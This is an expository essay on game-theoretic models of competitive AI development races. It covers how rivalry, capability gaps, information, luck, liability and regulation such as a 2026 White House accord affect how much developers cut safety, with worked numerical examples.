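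Two things could weaken the incentive to cut safety. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating if they can see what their rivals are doing. Coming first may also bring little advantage, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. If the latecomer's advantage is large enough, companies have little reason to cut safety for speed. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

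### Gan's calibrated race

Gan uses a similar argument to estimate how much faster competing developers would go than developers bound by a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Safety knowledge grows with time, so going slowly makes each new level of capability less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

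Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined value, they finish in 69 months with a 6 per cent probability. The rule cuts capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to 0.06 per cent. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the labs would finish in 30 months and the probability would be 47 per cent.

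Gan's model fixes safety's share of computing power at 5 per cent, so labs that race take computing power from customers rather than from safety. Competition can still make AI more dangerous without any developer shrinking its safety team, because racing leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

To explain why the labs go so fast, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. (When the total is small, one point of hazard is roughly one percentage point of catastrophe probability.) Under a common rule, the only drawback of delay is a later reward, so a month is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 points. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, since each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the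 contest for the prize.

The contest's share of the added catastrophe risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If he removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the externality first, it falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, the average is 44 per cent.

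All these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the 69 months is a result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest can reproduce the assumed race. The model also starts with identical labs, so it describes level rivals and cannot be used to predict whether a leader or a laggard would behave differently.

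In the model, one lab slowing down alone achieves little. If it reduces its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. The careful lab removes almost all the danger from its own work, but the other two are still racing. A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

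### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

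Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but faster research would offset part of the benefit. If every lab in the model had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4 per cent.

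Audits may discourage labs from cutting safety more than the model implies. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, so a bad audit cannot reduce their sales or damage their reputation. In reality it might, but customers can react only to results they see, and the accord does not require companies to publish them.

Experience in other industries suggests that penalties matter. Askell and colleagues compare two voluntary schemes, Responsible Care in the American chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. The accord has no such backing, but its signatories agreed to some deadlines on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on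 Thursday* (2026). They are to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

The accord also leaves some competitors out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and none of the signatories is Chinese. Companies that agreed among themselves to the kind of speed limit that works in Gan's model could also face antitrust suits, unless a government imposed the limit or gave them permission. Plaintiffs have already filed such suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

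## Rivals who are level

The three labs in Gan's model start level and stay level, so the model cannot show whether the race would be safer if one of them were ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) addressed that question in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They used the race model introduced in the first section to work out how careful competing teams would be if some were more able than others.

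Each team has a capability, *c*, and a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the previous section's example, where a win was worth 100, a loss 20 and a disaster 0, enmity was 0.8.

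A team without rivals would gain nothing by choosing a safety level below 1, so any lower level counts as safety cutting.

Subtracting safety from capability puts both on the same scale, so a team that leads by 1 in capability can take every precaution and still match a rival that takes none. If full precautions would take six months, a gap of 1 is a six-month lead and a gap of 0.1 is about 18 days.

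### How a gap protects safety

Suppose Alder and Birch are equally capable, both know it, and both plan a safety level of 0.8. At an enmity of 1, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.4. If Birch cut its safety to 0.79, it would win for certain and expect 0.79. Alder would respond by going to 0.78. Neither has a reason to stop until both reach 0, where disaster is certain. Milder enmity does not prevent this. At an enmity of 0.1, each expects 0.76 when both choose a safety level of 0.8, so Birch still gains by going to 0.79.

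Now suppose Alder leads by a gap of Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. Birch can win only if its own safety is below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most that much from winning. If it lets Alder win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Birch has no reason to undercut Alder once the two are equal:

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

Alder wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses this level, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster, a gap of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance, and a gap of 1 or more means no chance. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means an 80 per cent chance, and a gap of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

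*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's choice. As long as the gap is smaller than the enmity, the laggard's safety is the winner's safety minus the gap. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, Alder chooses a safety of 0.5 and Birch 0.1. Birch is more careless, but it loses, so nobody uses its system. It adds to the danger only by forcing Alder to cut safety. Without Birch, Alder would choose 1.

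A given gap protects safety more when enmity is lower, and enmity may be lower than talk of a race suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries racing to build superintelligence, allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of winning safely. Suppose that in the earlier example a disaster left the developer with a loss of 300 instead of with nothing. Losing to a rival would then be a fifth as bad as a disaster, so enmity would be 0.2 instead of 0.8. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety would rise from 0.125 to 0.5.

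Sharing the prize has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a promise by all competitors that the winner will donate part of any enormous profit. If they pledge half of the prize and value the donations as highly as their own profits, enmity halves. Neither change helps teams that are exactly level, because they cut safety to zero at any enmity above zero.

### What the teams know about each other

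A developer usually knows less about its rivals than Alder and Birch do here. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In each, every team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is larger, capability matters more in deciding the race and a team gains less by cutting safety.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All teams are in the same position, so all choose the same safety level. If one of two teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*. But it also loses that amount of safety in the half of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*).

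When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the weakest teams cut safety most. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*) in equilibrium, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, while a team with 1.8 chooses 0.9. The strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety would mostly add risk. The most capable team always wins, so the winner's safety level is very low only when every team is weak.

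When every team's capability is public, the rule from the previous section applies, and the winner is careless whenever the two best teams are close in capability, whether that capability is high or low.

We find the overall probability of disaster by averaging 1 − *s* for the winning team over all the capabilities the teams might draw. The results for two teams are as follows.

| What teams know | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
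|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2*e*) for both | 1 − µ/(2*e*), or 0 if µ is at least 2*e* |
| Own capability | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)) if µ is below 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3µ²) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − µ/(3*e*) if µ is below *e*, otherwise 1 − µ/(3*e*) + (µ − *e*)³/(3*e*µ²) |

Safety levels cannot go above 1. With some values filled in:

| Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
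|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. If teams do know their own ability, whether it is safer for them to also know their rivals' depends on how much ability matters and how much enmity there is. When ability matters a great deal, two teams are more likely to be close in ability than to both be weak, so public information is more dangerous. When ability matters less and enmity is moderate, public information is safer, because a team can discover that its rival is far behind and cut safety less.

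### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, which is why level teams cut safety to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states racing for a military technology, include luck by adding a number called decisiveness. It measures how reliably the higher score wins. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time. At 10 it wins 73 per cent of the time, and at 50 more than 99 per cent.

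Their payoffs imply that exactly level rivals choose a safety level of 2 divided by (decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, that is 0.2 rather than 0. At the same enmity and a decisiveness of 2 or less, level rivals take every precaution. The table below gives the results at an enmity of 1 when both teams know the gap. The second column covers Armstrong's fully decisive race, and the others use a decisiveness of 10.

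| Gap | Disaster, fully decisive | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Disaster | Part from laggard's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% | 40 points |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 42% | 79% | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 20% | 58% | 18 points |
| 1 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11% | 18% | 10 points |

The risk is still highest when rivals are level, but the laggard's carelessness now matters because the laggard sometimes wins. At a gap of 1, it wins only one race in nine, but those wins account for more than half of the risk. Luck makes the race safer when the teams are close, because a small cut in safety no longer decides the outcome, and more dangerous when they are far apart, because the reckless laggard has a chance of winning.

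Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over all capability gaps, risk is usually higher in more decisive races. When teams do not know their rivals' capabilities, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the researchers can prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one that is almost pure luck, though in their simulations risk also rises sharply between these extremes. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

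They illustrate the idea with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Extra effort had no clear effect on who would win, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was achievable, and work became faster and more secret. The United States carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the team had first calculated that ignition was improbable.

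Their example of hidden capabilities is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leadership boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. This shows a country hurrying because it thought it was losing, but a fast build-up is not evidence that anyone skipped precautions.

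In Gan's model, a more decisive contest also leads labs to put more of their computing power into capability research, and makes catastrophe more likely. In his baseline, three racing labs put in 50 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the contest is half as decisive, they put in 8 per cent and the probability falls to 49 per cent. If it is twice as decisive, they put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 per cent.

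Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. They are always exactly level, yet they slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research raises a danger that all of them share. So level rivals cut safety only if one of them could take the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* acknowledges that, in practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals.

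All these results assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, or in Gan's case that every lab's can. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model cases in between and find that the race gets more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more. A team's precautions then partly protect a prize that its rival will win, so it has less reason to take them. With enmity at 0.9, teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, choose a safety level 45 per cent lower when the winner's and loser's safety count equally than when only the winner's counts, provided that they were already cutting safety.

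### The number of rivals

When capabilities are public, adding competitors to Armstrong's model makes disaster more likely, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. The average gap between them is µ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. With µ and enmity both at 1, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap from a third to a sixth and raises the probability of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. But a newcomer changes the leader's behaviour only if it becomes the closest rival.

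Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it when each team knows only its own capability. Every team cuts safety more when it has more rivals, but the best of five teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and strong teams cut less. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. With µ at 5, the same change lowers the probability from 3 to 1 per cent.

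*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence first. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the probability of catastrophe if one of them succeeds rises.

They also find that reaching artificial general intelligence has a positive expected value for a firm only below a critical number of firms, but that firms keep racing above that number even though the expected value is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always make each firm go faster, but below the critical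 number they can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only two or three developers.

In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the industry's total instead of splitting a fixed amount. Two racing labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 per cent and four put in 95 per cent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total danger that each counts as its own. The size of these jumps depends on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger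 instead, labs may put less into research once there are more than three of them, but total risk still rises with each lab added, up to the five that Gan tried.

The two papers disagree more clearly about what happens when one firm promises to be careful. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a convincing promise by slowing down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on the number of labs and on how large the prize is compared with the business each lab keeps if it loses. When one of two labs slows down slightly, the other always follows. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A promise by one developer is therefore least reliable for slowing the race when there are many level rivals, which is also when the race is most dangerous.

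### A single race or many releases

Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, one team wins, and nothing happens afterwards. Real developers release several models a year. A developer whose model causes harm may lose customers before its next launch, pay a fine, or learn to test more carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lists regulation, reputation and repeated public signals among the factors its race game omits. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they could have modelled a race over time, but thought the simple version was enough to be useful.

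This objection is serious, but some of what is missing can be added without changing the basic result. Suppose a regulator fines the winner in proportion to how far its safety falls short of 1, up to half the value of the prize. At an enmity of 1, level rivals would stop cutting at a safety level of one third. A winner at that level would expect to gain a third of the prize's value and pay the same amount in fines, so winning would be worth no more than losing. The probability of disaster would fall from 100 per cent to 67 per cent. It would be 57 per cent with a gap of 0.1 and 17 per cent with a gap of 0.5. The fine lowers the risk for everyone, but the risk is still highest for close rivals. A loss of reputation that grew with the safety cut would work in the same way.

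The fine works only if the winner has to pay it even when a disaster follows. If the regulator could collect only from a company that survived, level rivals at an enmity of 1 would still cut safety to zero, because winning at any safety level would be better than losing. The threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe is therefore much weaker than a penalty for skipping tests.

Learning that the technology is more dangerous might not slow the race either. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit every competitor appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so its size does not deter them. In Armstrong's model, the size of the disaster does not deter exactly level teams either, but when there is a gap between teams, a worse disaster means lower enmity and so more safety.

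A harder objection to the one-shot model is that developers deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward careful rivals and punish cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies how level firms might coordinate their pace in this way. The reason to cooperate disappears if a developer believes that the next release will settle the contest for good. The one-shot model therefore poorly describes an ordinary product launch, where a rival can catch up within months and the lead is worth little. It better describes what might happen if developers came to believe that one of them was about to win permanently.

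Modelling the race over time also gives the laggard more options. In Armstrong's model, the laggard is careless but never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of states deciding when to use a risky technology, a laggard may wait until it has caught up, depending on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is.

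## Laggards who gamble to catch up

A laggard in Armstrong's model can choose only how careful to be, but a real laggard can also choose how much to gamble. It might train its next model with methods that give predictable results, or it might try an untested idea, which makes both a breakthrough and a complete failure more likely.

### Why being behind rewards risk

Suppose Alder and Birch will each release a model next month, and customers will choose whichever scores higher on a set of problems. With familiar methods, Birch expects to finish 10 points behind. The standard deviation of the gap is 5 points, which means the gap will be within 5 points of that about two times in three. Birch therefore has a 2 per cent chance of finishing ahead. If it used an untested method that had the same expected score but increased the standard deviation of the gap to 20 points, that chance would rise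 to 31 per cent.

The table shows the chance of finishing ahead from other positions and with a worse gamble that also lowers the expected score by 5 points.

| Expected position | Familiar methods | Gamble, same average | Gamble, worse average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 points behind | 2% | 31% | 23% |
| 40 points behind | almost 0% | 2% | 1% |

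Gambling lowers the leader's chance of winning, because it would probably have won anyway. A developer level with its rival gains nothing from a wider spread of results, and loses if the average result is worse. For a developer 10 points behind, even the gamble with the worse average makes winning ten times as likely, and losing by 40 points is no worse for it than losing by 10. A developer 40 points behind gains little, because most of its lucky results would still fall short.

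Such choices are common in research. *Gambling in Contests* (Ryvkin et al., 2022) gives the example of a researcher who can choose between a conventional project with predictable returns and a risky one with the same expected returns.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied an endless race whose players choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. He found conditions under which the leader picks the low-variance technology and the laggard the high-variance one, as when a losing sports team attacks because it has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* similarly finds that, in a two-stage patent race, the laggard is more likely than the leader to choose a risky path over a safer one that would need the same effort on average.

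In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (2007), Anderson and Cabral let players change the variance of the gap between them but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. In Cabral and Anderson's earlier working paper, a player's profit rises with its lead but stays within fixed limits, so a player far behind has little more to lose and one far ahead has little more to gain. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. Level rivals may therefore gamble too in a continuing race, although the table shows no benefit to them in a single contest.

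### How far behind is too far

A laggard can also quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models two firms that pay a running cost to stay in a race. Whichever firm is ahead may win the whole prize at any moment. Each firm can advance at a steady pace or take a risky path with variable progress. While it stays in the race, the follower takes the risky path, however slow that path is on average, because steady progress would leave it just as far behind. It quits if the gap grows too wide.

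Liu's equations imply how far behind a follower can fall before it quits. Suppose the leader wins after two years on average, the prize is worth ten years of running costs, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The risky path is as fast as the steady one on average, but a year on it usually brings between half a year's and a year and a half's progress. The follower then quits when it is about nine months behind. With half as much variation, it quits at four and a half months. If the prize doubles instead, it stays in until it is almost thirteen months behind. With no risky path, it would quit as soon as it fell behind, as followers often do in the patent races modelled by Fudenberg and colleagues.

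The leader may also gamble. If the risky path is no faster on average than the steady one, the leader stays on the steady path. If it is slightly faster, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to push the follower out. If it is much faster, both firms always take it.

### Bold bets, rushed releases and less safety work

In these models, a firm that gambles risks only its own progress. In AI, people use "gamble" for several different things, not all of which involve safety.

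A developer that commits its computing power to an untested training method is making a bold technical bet. It may waste a year's budget, but it hasn't cut safety, because it can test the finished model for as long as it would test any other. A developer does cut safety if it rushes a release and skips tests it would have finished had no rival been about to launch. It also cuts safety if it moves staff or computing power from safety research to capability research because of a rival.

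Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, describes a bold bet of this kind, in which the laggard chooses a different research path from the leader's, even a less promising one. Suppose Alder's method works 60 per cent of the time. If Birch used the same method, and it worked or failed for both, the gap would never change. If Birch instead used a different method that works 40 per cent of the time, it would gain ground whenever its method worked and Alder's failed, which happens 16 per cent of the time. But Alder would pull further ahead 36 per cent of the time, so its lead would tend to grow.

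Unlike a technical bet, cutting safety moves a developer forward by a fairly predictable amount and adds a chance of disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by the same factor whatever its position. The factor is about 4.5 with the paper's safety level of 0.85 for a racing country and a value of 0.1 for technological uncertainty. A level country's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent, a laggard's from 12 to 38 per cent, and a leader's from 88 to 97 per cent. Cutting safety in this model improves every country's chance of winning, and the level country's most, whereas the gamble in the first table improved only the laggards' chances.

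Whether a laggard can catch up by cutting safety also depends on the size of the gap. A developer six weeks behind could catch up by skipping six weeks of testing, but one nine months behind would still be seven and a half months behind and would need a technical breakthrough. We should therefore expect laggards to cut safety mainly when they are close, and distant laggards to make bold bets on new methods more often. These bets can still make a model more dangerous, because testers have less experience of how an unfamiliar kind of system fails, and the usual ten weeks of testing may find fewer of its problems.

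### Firms with little left to lose

Limited liability, which protects a company's owners from debts it cannot pay, gives some developers another reason to take risks. Suppose Alder has assets of $500 billion and Birch has $20 billion. Either could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, but this would add a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $300 billion of damage. Alder would have to pay for all the damage, so its expected cost is $3 billion and it waits. Birch could pay only $20 billion, so its expected cost is $0.2 billion and it releases the model. Birch would accept a chance of an accident of up to 5 per cent, while Alder would accept only a third of 1 per cent. If Birch's assets fell to $2 billion, it would accept up to 50 per cent.

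This incentive depends on a company's finances rather than its place in the capability race. A laggard may belong to a rich parent company with a lot to lose, and a leader may be deep in debt. Among laggards, those short of money have the most reason to cut safety.

The right to quit has a similar effect in Liu's model. A follower whose gamble fails can stop paying to compete, so it risks only a limited loss for a chance at the whole prize. It would have less reason to gamble if second place were worth more. Birch, in the example above, was not trying to win anything, so a better reward for second place would not by itself stop it from releasing early. Requiring developers to insure themselves against the full damage would stop it.

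### When both sides share the disaster

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models the laggard's gamble when a disaster would hurt everyone. Two states race to use a risky technology, such as a military application of AI, and learn more about it over time. Each decides when to deploy it, and whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. A disaster caused by either state harms both. Waiting gives a laggard time to catch up and to learn how to use the technology more safely.

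If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety.

A simplified version with Alder and Birch shows why. Birch is behind and will lose if it waits. It could deploy a poorly understood model now, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. Winning is worth 100, and losing is worth 20 if enmity is 0.8 or 80 if it is 0.2.

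| Enmity | Birch's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 80 | 77.4 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 20 | 19.4 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 20 | 39.6 |

Birch deploys only when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a real chance of winning. Even then, it would wait if it had a good enough chance of catching up. A one-in-four chance of winning later would make waiting worth 40, slightly more than deploying now.

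Now suppose that Alder, which understands the technology better, can deploy with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and that Birch could do the same if it caught up. When enmity is low or Birch is weak, Birch does not deploy while it is behind, so the total risk is 1 per cent. If it catches up, both deploy and the risk rises to 2 per cent, so the close race is more dangerous. When enmity is high and Birch is capable, Birch deploys even while it is behind, and the total risk is about 11 per cent. If it catches up, the risk falls to 2 per cent, so the close race is safer.

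This result assumes that level rivals stick with the version they understand. At an enmity of 0.8, Birch would accept the 10 per cent risk for a 3 per cent chance of winning if it were otherwise sure to lose. If it were level, with an even chance of winning, it would have more to lose, and would accept the risk only if the riskier version raised that chance above 57.5 per cent. But if the riskier version gave a large enough advantage, both rivals would use it, and the close race would again be the more dangerous one, as it is in Armstrong's model.

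### How a reckless laggard affects the leader

A leader that expects its rival to gamble may cut safety to finish first. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and Alder knows that Birch is about to deploy. If Alder waits, Birch's deployment has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't, Birch wins 30 per cent of the time. Waiting is therefore worth 68.4 to Alder. If Alder can win at once by deploying a more powerful version of its own system, it gains by doing so as long as that version's chance of causing a disaster is below 31.6 per cent. Alder might therefore accept up to about three times the risk that Birch's deployment poses. If Birch were going to wait, Alder would have no reason to take any extra risk.

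Alder gambles partly because a disaster caused by Birch would hurt Alder too. If Birch's failure hurt only Birch, Alder would win whenever Birch failed, and waiting would be worth 78.4. Alder would then accept a risk of up to 21.6 per cent.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), a game theory paper, suggests that safety levels may even become equal. In its model, players compete using a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and each decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest. In any equilibrium where players do not choose at random, they all choose the same restrictions, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. If developers behaved like this, comparing their safety measures would not reveal which company began cutting them and which companies followed.

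### When safer technology increases the risk

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making the riskiest technologies safer may achieve little, or even backfire, if competitors are not yet using them. People may use a technology more recklessly once it is safer, which researchers call risk compensation.

In the first row of the table above, Birch waits because the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and it would deploy only at a risk below about 7 per cent. If safety researchers reduced the risk to 6 per cent, Birch would deploy, and the chance that it causes a disaster would rise from zero to 6 per cent. Reducing the risk further, to 1 per cent, would lower that chance to 1 per cent, which is still higher than when Birch waited. In the third row, Birch would deploy at any risk up to about 55 per cent, so every improvement makes the race safer.

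Risk compensation is therefore a problem mainly for technologies that competitors are holding back. It is a weak argument against safety research on models that developers already sell. The calculation also ignores any benefits of the technology.

### Developers who copy success

In another group of models, developers imitate strategies that seem to work instead of calculating the best response to a rival. *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, simulates a population of developers that meet in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more.

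In one of its examples, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. If the prize is 100 and reaching it sooner makes it worth proportionately more, two safe developers get 50 each. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one gets 60 on average, while the safe one gets none of the prize. Two unsafe developers get 30 each on average. An unsafe developer does better than a safe one against either kind of rival, so unsafe development spreads, although everyone would be better off if everyone were safe.

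At that speed, unsafe development spreads against the developers' common interest when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the developers do better if they all develop unsafely. The 33 per cent threshold is based only on the developers' own payoffs, so it would be lower if it included harm to the public.

All of Han's developers start level, but one can fall behind during the race. Some follow a conditional strategy, beginning safely and then copying their rival's previous move. Against a rival that is always unsafe, such a developer falls behind in the first round. It then moves at the same speed as its rival, so it never catches up and gets none of the prize. To catch up, a laggard has to move faster than the leader or find a different path, not just copy the leader's unsafe behaviour.

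*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* presents an evolutionary model in which competition can favour conditional behaviour, such as switching to unsafe development after falling behind. According to the paper, earlier models often leave out this kind of behaviour.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, kept Han's game but gave some developers many more competitors than others, as when one firm sells in many markets and another sells in only one. In short races, where the final prize matters most, the developers with the most rivals tended to develop safely, and unsafe development was less common than when everyone had the same number of rivals. In long races, where developers earn most of their money along the way, those with the most rivals tended to develop unsafely. But in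 these long races, making one of them always develop safely, out of about a thousand developers, was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

The benefit of unequal connections almost disappeared when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals. The benefit seems to come from the higher total earnings of well-connected developers, which lead others to copy them. The simulations suggest that regulators could achieve a lot by concentrating on a few influential companies. They don't show how a laggard on capability behaves, because the simulated developers differ in their connections, not their technology. The frontier also has only a handful of developers, not a thousand, so one company's choice matters more directly.

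### Why a laggard might not gamble

A laggard may give up, which is called the discouragement effect, and then it has no competitive reason to cut safety. The follower in Liu's model gambles only within a certain distance of the leader, nine months in the example. If Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, they may all be close enough to gamble. But the nine-month figure depends on invented costs and prizes.

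A laggard that stays in the race may also add little danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that disaster comes from developing the most advanced technology, not from using it. In their model, a laggard adds nothing to the current risk until it overtakes the leader. It can still increase the risk indirectly, because at high levels of risk each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead assumes that disaster comes from deploying a poorly understood technology. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the harm. A laggard's badly protected model could help a criminal today, whereas loss of control seems more likely to happen first with the most capable AI system.

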